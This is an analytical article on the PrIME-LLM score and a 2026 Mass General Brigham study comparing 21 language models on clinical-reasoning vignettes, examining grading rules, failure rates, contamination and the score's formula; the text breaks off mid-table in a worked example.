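# The PrIME-LLM score and how 21 AI models compared in the Mass General Brigham clinical reasoning study

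## What the study tested and why a new score was proposed

PrIME-LLM (Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for Large Language Models) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well an AI model works through a medical case, from the first symptoms to the treatment. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, introduced it in April 2026. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models from five developers on 29 published patient cases. The models were versions of ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google DeepMind), Grok (xAI) and DeepSeek. Their scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. They did worst at differential diagnosis, the step at which a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and generally did best at naming the final diagnosis once test results were available.

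Arya Rao, an MD-PhD student at Harvard Medical School, and 16 co-authors ran the analyses between January and December 2025 and published them in *JAMA Network Open* on 13 April 2026. The corresponding author was Marc Succi, executive director of Mass General Brigham's MESH Incubator. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Rao is partly supported by an award from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which had no role in the study. The release lists one disclosure, Adam Landman's unrelated consulting for a medical device cybersecurity council at Abbott.

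### The stages of a workup

A large language model, or model for short, is an AI system that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes answers by predicting one fragment of text after another. A workup is the series of questions, examinations and tests a doctor uses to get from a patient's complaint to a diagnosis.

When a patient comes in short of breath, the doctor asks when it started, what makes it worse and what other symptoms there are, then listens to the heart and lungs. Several conditions may still fit. Heart failure and asthma can look much alike, as Succi pointed out in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, and pneumonia, anaemia or a blood clot in the lung can also cause breathlessness. The differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

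The doctor uses the list of possible conditions to decide what to test for. If a blood clot is left off the list, nobody may look for one. If the list is too long, the patient has unnecessary scans. Diagnostic testing comes next and might include a chest X-ray, blood tests or a CT scan. The results rule out some conditions and support others until one remains, which is the final diagnosis. Management is what the doctor then does about the condition, and it differs considerably between asthma and heart failure, for example.

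Succi argues for watching the early steps partly because mistakes there can waste time and money. He told Medical Economics in *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that a model may reach the right final diagnosis but order too many tests first, or delay a stroke patient for an hour over conditions that should not have been on the list of possible diagnoses.

The cases in the study follow the same order. They come from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work from the drug company Merck Sharp & Dohme, which publishes short patient cases, or vignettes, with questions at each stage. For most questions, the reader has to select every correct option from a list. In a differential diagnosis question, for example, the reader selects the conditions they cannot yet rule out. This is easier than a doctor's task, because a doctor starts without a list. Besides the questions for the four stages,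 a fifth, miscellaneous type tests medical knowledge that is relevant to the case but not necessarily to the patient. These five question types are the domains that PrIME-LLM combines.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The 2026 study follows up on earlier work by Rao, Pang and colleagues. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023) tested one model, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT available on 9 January 2023, on all 36 vignettes then on the *MSD Manual*'s website. The paper appeared as a preprint on 26 February 2023 and in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* on 22 August.

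ChatGPT had already taken professional exams in medicine, law, accounting and other fields. The researchers wanted to know whether it could take in a case piece by piece and use the earlier pieces to answer later questions. They therefore kept each vignette in a single session, and opened a new session for the next one so that one patient's details wouldn't affect another's answers. They pasted in the case text and the questions in the manual's wording. This version of ChatGPT could not read images, so they dropped every question that depended on one. It could not search the internet either. Because a chatbot may give different answers to the same question, three people each ran every vignette once, with identical prompts.

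ChatGPT earned a point for each decision that agreed with the manual. If a question listed eight tests and asked which of them suited the patient, each test counted as a separate decision. Agreeing with the manual on six of the eight would score 75% for that question, even though the answer as a whole was wrong. Two scorers independently entered ChatGPT's answers into the manual's web pages, and their scores matched. Each question's final score was the average of the three runs.

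By this measure, ChatGPT was right 71.7% of the time overall (95% confidence interval 69.3% to 74.1%). The table shows the results by stage, and its last column compares each stage with the miscellaneous questions, after adjustment for the patient's age and gender and the urgency of the case. The management percentage comes from Mass General Brigham's announcement at the time, *ChatGPT Shows ‘Impressive’ Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*.

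| Stage | Accuracy | Compared with miscellaneous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 60.3% | 15.8 points lower |
| Diagnostic testing | roughly 70% (inferred) | 6.6 points lower, not statistically significant |
| Final diagnosis | 76.9% | less than 1 point apart, not statistically significant |
| Management | 68% | 7.4 points lower |

The article's text gives no percentage for diagnostic testing. The figure of roughly 70% is calculated from the other rows, which put the miscellaneous questions at about 76%, so its accuracy depends on that calculation.

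Rao and colleagues attributed ChatGPT's 16.6-point rise between differential and final diagnosis to having more information. For the differential, it had only the patient's history, symptoms and physical examination; for the final diagnosis, it also had test results. The rise appeared within most individual vignettes, so it was not caused by a few unusual cases. But the task also changed, from keeping several conditions open to settling on one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the added information from the effect of the different task.

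ChatGPT's 60.3% on the differential questions was also not very far above chance if the researchers scored them in the same way as their example about tests. In that example, each option on the list is a yes-or-no decision, so flipping a coin for each one would match the answer key about half the time.

On testing and management questions, it sometimes recommended tests or treatments that the patient did not need. On several diagnosis questions, it gave no diagnosis even though it had all the necessary information. When a question called for a number, such as a drug dose, it tended to name the right drug but give the wrong dose. It scored highest (83.8%) on the vignette of a 28-year-old man with testicular cancer and lowest (55.9%) on that of a 31-year-old woman whose recurrent headaches came from a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour usually found in the adrenal gland. The authors suggest that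 accuracy may depend on how common a disease is, though two cases are weak evidence for that. The patient's age and gender and the urgency of the case made no measurable difference. Together, all the factors in the analysis, including question type, accounted for only 8.3% of the variation in accuracy.

Of the 36 vignettes, 34 were already online by September 2021, when ChatGPT's training data ended, so it may have learned from the cases used to test it. The researchers called this immaterial because the manual's answers represent the standard of care, and a useful tool ought to agree with them however it reached them. Their reasoning is fair for judging ChatGPT's answers on textbook cases, but it doesn't address how ChatGPT would do with a patient whose case nobody has written up.

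Succi put the overall result at about the level of someone just out of medical school, but acknowledged that there was no real benchmark. This was a guess, because no doctors or students took the same test. He has also said that the 2023 and 2026 studies used the same questions, but the 2023 paper reports 36 vignettes and the 2026 paper reports 29, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. Differential diagnosis was the weakest area in both studies.

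### The case for a new measure

The 2023 paper reported ChatGPT's overall accuracy, 71.7%, and broke it down by type of question. That was enough for one model, but comparing 21 models across five domains involves 105 accuracies. The group wanted a single figure that was easy to interpret and that, unlike overall accuracy, would penalise uneven performance.

Many of the best-known tests of medical AI use multiple-choice questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination or from specialist board exams. These questions are easy to obtain and mark, but Rao and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that such questions mostly test whether a model can retrieve what it has learned. They consider them a poor test of how it copes when facts arrive gradually and one decision leads to another. Succi had made the same complaint in Healio's *Q&A* (2023), where he described board exams as very different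 from the way doctors practise. His group had therefore divided the ChatGPT test into the parts of a patient visit.

In *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy*, which the Mass General Brigham study cites, Shieh, Tran and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT 4.0 on 63 diseases, using an exam-style question and a published report of a real patient for each. It identified 54 of the diseases from the exam questions (85.7%) and 47 from the case reports (74.6%). The case-report figure includes cases in which the right disease was ChatGPT's second or third suggestion. Its first suggestion was right in 33 of the 63 (52%). So exam questions overstate how well a model diagnoses real cases. However, the test covered only naming the disease, so it doesn't show how much a model's performance differs between the stages of a workup.

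Rao and colleagues' second complaint is about newer, broader benchmarks. They say that HealthBench, OpenAI's test for health conversations, and similar evaluations use language models to write both the test cases and the rubrics, the criteria for marking an answer. In their view, this casts doubt on whether the cases are realistic and the marks measure what they should. The *MSD Manual* vignettes avoid this problem because independent clinical experts write them and other experts review them before publication.

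The last argument, which shaped the score, is that an average can hide a weakness in one domain. If one model gets 88% in all five domains and another gets 97% in four but 52% in differential diagnosis, both average 88%. A hospital that saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer either model, even though the second gets nearly half of its early decisions wrong. PrIME-LLM is calculated from the area of a five-sided figure with one corner for each domain, which gives the second model a lower score. Succi told Medical Economics that health care depends on predictability and consistency, and that a score should therefore penalise uneven performance.

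Readers can see the 52% at once when the five accuracies are side by side, so a single number is not necessarily the best remedy. The combined score shows that one model did worse than another but not where it did worse, which may matter more to a hospital. The score is useful mainly for ranking many models quickly, and it should be reported with the separate accuracies.

### What the authors want the score for

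According to Mass General Brigham, Succi proposes that AI developers and the hospital leaders who have to judge new products use the score. Both could run the same test on each release and compare the result with earlier ones. He had asked for something similar in 2023, when he told Healio that hospitals should study these systems themselves instead of relying on companies' claims.

Rao and colleagues point to health products and announcements that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had put out by 2026. They wrote their paper partly to check the claim that general-purpose models are ready to deal with patients directly, which is also why they chose off-the-shelf models over specialised medical ones. Succi told Medical Economics that patients are far more likely to use ChatGPT or Claude than a specialised model, and that most primary care doctors have no means of running one.

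The method can produce a score from any clinical benchmark with several kinds of task, not just these 29 vignettes, using a figure with one corner for each. The authors hope that others will apply it to newer models and to systems with added tools, such as access to clinical guidelines. They do not intend PrIME-LLM to show whether a model is as good as a doctor, and the study included no doctors for comparison.

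## The cases, the prompts and the model settings

The 29 vignettes come from the January 2025 update of the *MSD Manual*'s online case studies, which anyone can read. The manual is called the *Merck Manual* in the United States and Canada. Rao and colleagues gave the models each patient's details in the manual's order and kept the wording of its questions.

### A case from first complaint to treatment

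Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in a 62-yr-old Man* is a good example of the format. Rao and colleagues do not name their 29 cases in the main text, so this may not be one of them.

The man comes to his primary care clinic about chest pain that began two months earlier. He feels pressure in the middle of his chest only when he exerts himself, and it usually goes away after 10 to 15 minutes of rest. He noticed it more last week, when he had to shovel snow. Moving and breathing don't make it worse, and he has no breathlessness, nausea or sweating with it. He first thought it was indigestion.

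The case then covers a review of systems, a head-to-foot checklist of symptoms, and the man's medical history. According to Merck Manuals, he has high blood pressure and acid reflux, he has smoked for 25 years, and his father had a heart attack at 43. His physical examination is nearly normal. Merck Manuals lists a high blood pressure of 162/86, but his lungs are clear, his heart sounds are normal, and pressing on his chest does not bring on the pain.

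The reader then reaches the first question, which is about the differential diagnosis. The reader must say which diagnoses "cannot be excluded at this time", in Merck Manuals' wording, and may select more than one. The pattern of the pain suggests a heart problem, but a model that sensibly picks only the most likely condition can still get the question wrong, because the question is about every diagnosis that remains possible.

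The table covers the rest of the case. For the immediate steps, further testing, diagnosis and closing questions, the last column is based on the titles in the case's menu.

| Step | New information since the last question | What the reader must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | Symptoms, medical history, examination | Which conditions are still possible |
| Immediate steps | None | What to do first |
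| Test interpretation | First test result and an ECG | What the ECG shows |
| Relevant testing | None | Which further tests to order |
| Diagnosis | Second set of test results | Which condition the man has |
| Treatment orders | None | Which next steps are most appropriate |
| Questions 1 to 4 | None | Probably general knowledge related to the case |

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Merck Manuals supplies it as a picture, so a model that accepts only text cannot answer that question properly. The Merck Manuals wording of the treatment question again allows more than one option.

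The man has angina pectoris, chest discomfort that occurs when the heart muscle briefly gets too little blood. Unlike a heart attack, it does not kill any of the muscle. According to the Merck Manuals, doctors diagnose it from symptoms, an ECG and stress testing. Treatment may include drugs such as aspirin, nitrates, beta-blockers and statins, or a procedure to open or bypass the narrowed arteries.

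Other cases are shorter or longer. Merck Manuals' *Dyspnea and Back Pain in a 24-yr-old Man* has one set of test results and, judging by its menu, about six questions. Merck Manuals' *Shortness of breath in a 68 y/o man* has three rounds of results, each followed by a diagnosis step, and about 13 questions. MSD Manuals' *Leg Tingling in 20-yr-old Woman* has two differential diagnosis steps, but one seems more common. If that holds for most of the 29 cases, a model's accuracy in differential diagnosis is measured on only about 30 questions.

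### Whether the models saw the answer options

Rao and colleagues do not say outright in the main text whether the models saw the manual's answer options, but the models probably did. The researchers report presenting the prompts exactly as the manual does, and a question containing the words "which of the following" makes little sense without a list. They also describe the questions as select-all-that-apply, although not every question in the manual is. Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in 74-Yr-Old Man*, for example, allows only one answer to its ECG question.

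It is unclear whether the models saw the manual's options, because the scorers matched each model's "free-text output" to them. A model may have read the options and replied in sentences, or it may have answered without seeing them. In Mass General Brigham's press release, Rao says the models struggle at the "open-ended start of a case", which sounds more like a test without options. But Rao may have meant only that the models had little information at the start.

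Whether a model sees the answer options matters most for differential diagnosis. A model that sees them has to judge each condition on a list, while one that doesn't has to think of every condition the manual counts as correct, and could lose credit for omitting one that many doctors would also omit. In that case, the test's design would partly explain a high failure rate.

Telling someone that they "may" select more than one option does not make clear that they must find every correct one. The researchers began each conversation with a system message, a standing instruction to the model, that defined the clinical task, but the main text does not include its wording. If the researchers used it to tell the models to select everything that applied, the ambiguity in the manual's questions would matter much less.

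### Keeping the whole case in view

The researchers reached 18 of the 21 models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. A model reached this way does not automatically retain earlier requests, so with each new question the researchers sent the whole conversation again: the system message, all the patient details and questions so far, and the model's previous answers.

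For GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro and GPT-o3-Mini, the researchers used OpenAI's web interface instead. They entered the parts of each case in order within a single session and relied on the website to keep track of the conversation.

Both methods should give a model the same facts about the patient, but the researchers had less control over the web sessions. A chat website usually adds its developer's instructions to a conversation, and these can affect how a model answers. Rao and colleagues list the mix of access methods as a limitation. They do not report testing the same model both ways, so it is hard to tell whether the method affected the scores.

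### What happened after a wrong answer

According to Mass General Brigham, the researchers gave the models more information and moved them on to the next stage even if they had failed the differential diagnosis. A model that left angina off its list in the chest pain case would still receive the ECG and later test results, and could then name angina at the diagnosis step.

The same applies to a model that chooses the wrong tests. The first results step in Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in 74-Yr-Old Man* presents the results of "appropriate testing". The patient's troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, is 0.6 nanograms per millilitre, and a note beside the result says that anything above 0.5 is positive. Unlike a doctor who forgot to order the troponin test, a model that had not asked for it would still get the result and the threshold for interpreting it.

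The models had to choose tests, and the scorers marked their choices, but the models received the results in the manual's script whatever they had chosen. Succi gave TechTarget a different account, in which the model has to "order its own lab test" and then gets information based on the tests it ordered.

The fixed script gives every model the same facts about the patient at each step, so the researchers can measure final diagnosis separately from the choice of tests. If each model had received only the results it asked for, a low score for final diagnosis could have come from poor test choices earlier on. But a model may look more capable than it would if it had to manage the case alone, because its final diagnosis score reflects how well it names a disease after an expert has picked the tests.

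Early mistakes could still have made later answers worse. Each request included the model's previous answers, so a poor initial list of conditions stayed in the prompt at every later step and might have led the model to repeat its first diagnosis despite new results. Rao and colleagues do not report whether models that failed the differential diagnosis in a case were also more likely to miss the final diagnosis.

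The models did not have to question the patient either. In the chest pain case, someone has already asked whether the pain comes on with exertion and whether the man's father had heart trouble. Susana Manso García, a general practitioner who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, pointed out that vignettes leave out the interaction between doctor and patient. In practice, much of the information comes from that interaction.

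### Settings and number of responses

The researchers used each model's default settings, with these conditions:

- Web search, browsing and the retrieval of outside documents were off wherever a model had them.
- Where a model had an optional reasoning setting, the researchers did not enable it.
- Each model worked through every vignette three times, in independent runs.

The repeated runs show how much a model's results vary on the same cases, but they do not add any new patients.

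Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off because they wanted to assess "the base models only". This affected some models more than others, because GPT-o1 always works through intermediate steps before it answers, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet does so at length only if the user turns on an option. The choice complicates their comparison of reasoning models with the rest, and people who use the option may get better answers than the scores suggest.

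The study covered 16,254 responses, with 21 models each answering 258 questions in three separate runs. There were about nine questions per vignette, so the chest pain case, which has ten, is close to the average length.

It is less clear how the total fits with how the researchers handled image questions. They excluded these questions from scoring for models that could not read images. They assessed 18 models on images, so the other three presumably accepted only text. If there were 258 questions and those three models skipped some of them, the total would be lower than 16,254.

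The simplest explanation is that all 21 models received all 258 questions, and the researchers then left some of the text-only models' answers out of the scores. In support of this, they write in their description of the statistical analysis that all models answered each question. The total of 16,254 responses alone does not prove it, because 260 questions, 14 of them with images, would produce the same total if three models skipped the image questions.

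The text-only models were scored on fewer questions than the others. Excluding the image questions may have put them at a slight disadvantage, because several of the other models did better on image questions than on text questions.

### Public cases and training data

Because the cases are public, they may have been in the models' training data. All but two of the vignettes in the group's 2023 study were online by September 2021. If all 29 cases come from that set, at least 27 were online by then, well before any of the 21 models came out.

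Exposure would most likely raise the scores. A model that had learned the chest pain case could recall that the answer was angina without working it out from the symptoms. Rao and colleagues acknowledge in 2026 that they cannot fully rule out exposure, and they no longer argue, as they did in their 2023 paper, that it does not matter.

The effect may also differ between stages. The closing page of the chest pain case names the disease in ordinary text and describes how to diagnose and treat it. The options for the differential diagnosis question appear to load separately in an interactive quiz, so a program that collects text from websites could easily miss them. A model trained on such text would be more likely to recall the final diagnosis than the correct differential diagnosis options. Some of the gap between the two stages could therefore come from memory, though it is impossible to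 tell how much from the study.

Contamination is a concern because a model might recognise a particular patient's case from its training data. General reading about angina, which the *MSD Manual* covers in a separate chapter, should not count as contamination, since doctors learn from textbooks too. Researchers could check for contamination by writing new cases in the same format and keeping them offline until after the test. If a model did much worse on new cases that were no harder, it had probably memorised the original ones.

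### Working without tools

The models also had no access to clinical guidelines, medical calculators or other tools. They answered without retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Rao and colleagues expect that such additions could improve results, particularly in the later stages of a case. They present their scores as a baseline rather than the best these models could do.

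This limit probably pushes the scores below what a well-equipped system could achieve, a point Manso García also made in her comments for Science Media Centre Spain. A guideline could help a model choose a treatment, and a calculator could help it work out a dose. It is less clear that tools would fix the differential diagnosis. Peter Attia MD's *clinical performance of ai models*, a commentary on his website, suggests that reference works and structured reasoning tools could help a model build and rank its list, but leaves open how large any improvement would be.

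The researchers turned off web search. The vignettes were public, so a model with search could have looked up the answers, which would have made the test unfair.

The choice makes the results harder to apply to patients. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home may well have web search, which could make the answer better than the study suggests. But that person is unlikely to type a complete medical history, a doctor's examination findings and the results of all the right tests.

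## How answers became accuracy and failure rates

Nine medical students, all co-authors of the paper, marked the models' answers. The models replied in free text, so a student first worked out which of the manual's options the model had chosen in each reply, then checked those choices against the manual's answer key. Rao and colleagues call their rubric deterministic, meaning the same answer should get the same mark whoever marks it.

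An answer earned full credit only if it explicitly included every correct option and left out every incorrect one. In the chest pain case, a model would not earn full credit for the differential diagnosis if it missed one condition that was still possible or added one that the manual considers excluded.

The researchers calculated two figures from the marks. Accuracy is the proportion of each question the model got right, averaged over its three runs. The failure rate is the share of questions the model did not answer fully correctly. PrIME-LLM combines the accuracies and does not use the failure rates, including the rate of over 80% in differential diagnosis that made most of the headlines.

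### One grader per answer

Only one student marked each response. If the students shared the 16,254 responses equally, each marked about 1,800. Different students usually marked the three runs of a vignette.

In the 2023 study, two people scored every answer and never disagreed. That is only mildly reassuring about the 2026 grading, because they scored one model's answers and the students scored answers from 21 models. No answer was marked twice in 2026, so nobody can calculate how often two students would have agreed. A second student could have re-marked a few hundred responses to provide an estimate.

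Students scoring the same free-text answer could disagree. Suppose the options include heart attack and unstable angina, a dangerous form of angina that can come on at rest, and a model writes "acute coronary syndrome", a term that covers both. One student might credit the model with both options, and another with neither because it did not name them. Students might also disagree about whether a reply that pneumonia is "possible but unlikely" counts as choosing pneumonia. The rubric may settle such cases, but the article's main text does not explain how.

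Grading errors affect the failure rate more than accuracy, because misreading one option is enough to turn a perfect answer into a failure. If a student grader misread 2% of options at random, about 15% of answers to questions with eight options would contain at least one misreading. Failed answers would be marked perfect less often, because the grader would have to misread the only option the model got wrong. At that error rate, a model that really failed 80% of its differential diagnosis questions would appear to fail about 83%, so careless marking is unlikely to explain the headline failure rate.

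If the students had marked very differently from one another, accuracy should have varied widely between the repeated runs, but the standard errors of the models' overall accuracy were no more than about 0.02. Comparing runs would not reveal a habit that all the students shared, such as giving vague answers the benefit of the doubt. The main text also does not mention whether the students knew which model they were marking. A student who expected GPT-5 to do well might have read its vaguer answers more generously.

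### The unstated rule for partial credit

The main text explains what earns full credit but not how much credit a partly correct answer gets. It refers readers to eFigure 2, a supplementary figure, for the marking scheme.

The definition of accuracy could mean that answers received no partial credit. Each answer would then be right or wrong, and a question's accuracy would be the share of the three runs in which the model got it right. A model that matched the answer key in two of the three runs would have an accuracy of 67% on that question.

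The results make it very unlikely that partly right answers earned no credit. Without partial credit, accuracy would normally be 100% minus the failure rate. Failure rates above 80% for differential diagnosis and below 40% for final diagnosis would then put the two accuracies more than 40 points apart. They are only 21 points apart in the regression by Rao and colleagues, which estimates how accuracy varies with the type of question.

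The researchers most likely used the scoring rule from the group's 2023 study, which treated every option on the list as a separate decision worth a point. They used the same manual in both studies, but they do not confirm in the main text of the 2026 paper that they kept the rule. They could instead have given credit for the share of correct options the model found, or for the overlap between the model's list and the manual's.

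### An invented answer sheet

The choice of rule can change a score considerably. In this invented example, a woman has been short of breath for three days, and the task is to identify which of eight conditions are still possible.

| Condition | Answer key | Model's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Possible | Selected | Right |
| Pneumonia | Possible | Selected | Right |
| Asthma | Possible | Selected | Right |
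| Anaemia | Possible | Selected | Right |
| Blood clot in the lung | Possible | Not selected | Wrong |
| Panic attack | Excluded | Selected | Wrong |
| Broken rib | Excluded | Not selected | Right |
| Inhaled object | Excluded | Not selected | Right |

The model found four of the five possible conditions, missed the blood clot and added a panic attack. The next table shows its score under four rules. The last column shows the scores for a model that selects all eight conditions.

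| Rule | This answer | All eight selected |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each right decision | 6 of 8, or 75% | 5 of 8, or 63% |
| Share of correct options found | 4 of 5, or 80% | 5 of 5, or 100% |
| Overlap: correct options selected, divided by all options that are in the key or the answer | 4 of 6, or 67% | 5 of 8, or 63% |
| Full credit or nothing | 0% | 0% |

The model's answer looks reasonably good under the first three rules, but it counts as a failure under the last, just as a blank answer would.

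### High accuracy with a high failure rate

Peter Attia MD puts the models' accuracy in differential diagnosis at around 75%, although all 21 had failure rates above 80%. Both figures can be true because a model fails a question if it makes even one mistake, and it has several chances to make one when the answer is a list.

Suppose a model gets each of eight options right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it gets all eight right is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so its accuracy would be 80% and its failure rate about 83%.

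A model with 90% accuracy per option would still fail 57% of the eight-option questions, and it would need about 92% accuracy to pass half of them. The failure rate also rises with the number of options. At 80% accuracy per option, it would be 59% with four options and 93% with twelve.

In practice, mistakes probably cluster. A model that takes a lung problem for a heart problem may leave out several lung conditions at once. The more the mistakes are concentrated in a few questions, the lower the failure rate for a given accuracy. At one extreme, a model that got three quarters of its lists perfectly right and every option wrong on the rest would have 75% accuracy and a 25% failure rate. At the other, a model that made two mistakes on every list of eight would have the same accuracy but a 100% failure rate.

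The reported figures are much closer to the second case. If accuracy was 75% and the failure rate was between 80% and 100%, the average failed answer earned between 69% and 75% of the available credit. Most failures were therefore incomplete or overlong lists rather than completely wrong ones.

That makes the failure rate less alarming, but 75% accuracy still isn't strong. If each option counted as a decision, a model could score 63% on the invented sheet by selecting every option.

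Rao and colleagues also do not explain in the main text how they combined repeated runs into a failure rate. They define the rate as a share of questions, but each model answered every question three times. They may have counted each run separately, or counted a question as failed unless all three answers were perfect. If a model had an even chance of a perfect answer in each run, independently of the others, its failure rate would be 50% by the first method and 88% by the second.

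### What "over 80%" became in the news

According to Mass General Brigham's press release, all the models failed to produce an "appropriate" differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The students were checking for an exact match with the manual's list. That is a narrower test than most readers would expect, since they would take an appropriate list to be one that a sensible doctor could work from. The invented answer with an added panic attack would have failed even if it had included the blood clot.

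Succi was more precise in Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis*, saying that the models failed to get "the full list" more than 80% of the time. An incomplete list therefore counted as a failure, but his wording doesn't show whether a list with an extra condition did too.

News reports described the failures less precisely. Iraola Iribarren (2026), writing for Euronews, began by saying that models failed to produce "an appropriate early diagnosis", though the article later used the term differential diagnosis. In Becker's Hospital Review, the headline *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* suggests that the patient's condition was missing from the models' answers, but the article correctly describes the task as generating a list of possible diagnoses.

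*AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, made the strongest claim. It reported "incorrect medical diagnoses in over 80% of cases" when the chatbots had incomplete information about the patient. The study did not find that, because a model could fail the differential diagnosis even when its list included the patient's actual condition. The main text does not report how often this happened.

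The paper is not entirely consistent about the failure rate for differential diagnosis. In the abstract, the rate is above 0.80 for all models, and HealthDay (2026) and *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*, a HealthManagement article, reported the same. In the results section, however, Rao and colleagues describe failure rates as "often exceeding 0.80", which suggests that some were lower.

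The two statements may describe different breakdowns of the same data. The sentence in the results section refers to a figure that divides failure rates by patients' age and sex. For example, a model could fail more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions overall but fewer than 80% of those about children. The abstract is clearer about whole models, and it is consistent with the press release.

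Becker's Hospital Review reports that failure rates reached 100% for some models in certain scenarios. If a scenario means a single vignette, this is unsurprising, because many vignettes seem to have only one differential diagnosis question. A model that missed the same condition in all three runs would have a 100% failure rate for that case.

### The 90% figure for final diagnosis

The press release also reports that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. If this were the strict measure, every model's failure rate would be below 10%. The abstract only puts the failure rates below 0.40, which would be an odd limit if none of them reached 0.10. Becker's Hospital Review reports rates "as low as 9%" for the best models, which implies that other models did worse.

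The 90% is therefore probably an accuracy figure that includes partial credit. Peter Attia MD reports accuracies of about 85% to 95% for final diagnosis and management together. The regression also supports this, because adding its 21-point difference to an accuracy of around 75% in differential diagnosis gives about 96% for final diagnosis.

Partial credit can make a model look much better at final diagnosis than it is. Suppose a question lists eight conditions, only one of them correct, and a model picks the wrong one. If each option is scored as a separate decision, the model has made two mistakes, selecting a wrong condition and leaving out the right one. Its other six decisions are correct, so it scores 75% despite the wrong diagnosis. A model that named the right condition in only 60% of such questions would have an accuracy of 90%. We don't know whether the students marked final diagnoses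 this way, but the example shows how a model could have accuracy above 90% and a failure rate close to 40%.

If the 90% is accuracy, the press release compares a strict figure for the early stage with a lenient one for the late stage, and part of the gap would then come from the change of measure. Medical Economics repeated the two numbers and reported that the researchers saw the gap as the difference between a search engine and a clinician. On the strict measure, the models failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions and less than 40% of the final diagnosis questions. On accuracy, the two stages differed by about 21 points. Differential diagnosis is clearly the weaker stage on either measure, but the difference is less dramatic than an 80% failure rate set beside a 90% success rate suggests.

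### Whether strict marking is fair

Strict marking makes sense when a single omission can do serious harm. The invented answer was right about six of eight conditions, but the one it left out was a blood clot in the lung, which can kill, so a score of 75% makes the answer look safer than it is.

Succi's concern about unnecessary tests is also a reason to penalise extra conditions. He told Hall (2026), in *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning*, that a wrong differential could lead to 20 unnecessary tests. If extra conditions are not penalised, a model can do well by listing as many as possible. The blogger allenlimd criticises another study of medical AI on these grounds in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, pointing out that the AI's advantage was largest where the marking most rewarded long lists. Under the strict rule, a model that selects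 every option fails any question with at least one incorrect option.

But the strict rule treats all mistakes alike. A list fails whether its only mistake is leaving out the blood clot or adding a panic attack, even though the omission could kill the patient and the addition might only add a few minutes of conversation. Counting each option as a decision doesn't solve this, because both lists would score 88%. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to give more weight to dangerous conditions.

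The failure rates under this rule also depend heavily on the answer key. Two good doctors can disagree about whether a condition is still worth considering after the first examination, and a model that differs from the key on one such condition fails the whole question. No doctors took the test, so there is no human failure rate to compare with the models' 80%.

Stages are also hard to compare because a differential diagnosis question may have several right answers, which gives a model more ways to fail, while a final diagnosis question usually has one. Failure rates would therefore differ somewhat even if the models were equally good at both. This cannot explain the whole difference, because accuracy was also lower in differential diagnosis, although partial credit may work differently on the two kinds of question.

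Reporting both measures, as Rao and colleagues do, is better than choosing one. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026), a benchmark in which models have to follow long rulebooks, does the same. In one task, models assign diagnosis codes to a hospital discharge summary. Exact match shows whether a model got the whole set of codes right, and partial credit shows how much of the set it recovered.

They separately check whether the model's first code matches the patient's main diagnosis. A similar check would be useful for the *MSD Manual* cases. Researchers could report how often a model's first list included the patient's actual condition and how often it left out a potentially fatal one.

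## How the PrIME-LLM score is calculated and what it rewards

A radar plot, or spider chart, shows several measurements on axes that spread out from one centre. The plots in the Mass General Brigham study have five axes, 72 degrees apart, one for each domain. Each point shows a model's accuracy in that axis's domain, from 0% at the centre to 100% at the outer end. Straight lines join neighbouring points to form a five-sided figure. If a model gets everything right, the figure is a regular pentagon, and lower accuracy in a domain moves that corner towards the centre.

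The PrIME-LLM score is the area of the model's figure divided by the area of the full pentagon. Rao and colleagues calculate a separate score for each of a model's three runs.

### From areas to a formula

The paper's main text defines the score only in words. The formula below follows from that definition, and the accuracies in the worked examples are invented.

Lines from the centre to the five points cut the figure into five triangles. Two sides of each triangle are the accuracies in neighbouring domains, and the angle between them is 72 degrees. The area of a triangle is half the product of two sides, multiplied by the sine of the angle between them. If r₁ and r₂ are the accuracies in the first two domains, the triangle between those spokes has an area of ½ × r₁ × r₂ × sin 72°. For a perfect model, both accuracies are 1, so each triangle has an area of ½ × sin 72°. The ½ and the sine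 cancel when one total is divided by the other, which leaves:

S = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

The score is the average of five products, each multiplying one domain's accuracy by the next domain's. In medical statistics, *Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety* (Daly, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2020) had already applied the same calculation to radar plots with four axes.

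For example, a model might have accuracies of 0.75 in differential diagnosis, 0.83 in diagnostic testing, 0.95 in final diagnosis, 0.88 in management and 0.90 on the miscellaneous questions. This example assumes that the domains go around the radar plot in that order, which is how the caption to the paper's radar plots lists them.

| Neighbouring domains | Accuracies | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing | 0.75 × 0.83 | 0.6225 |
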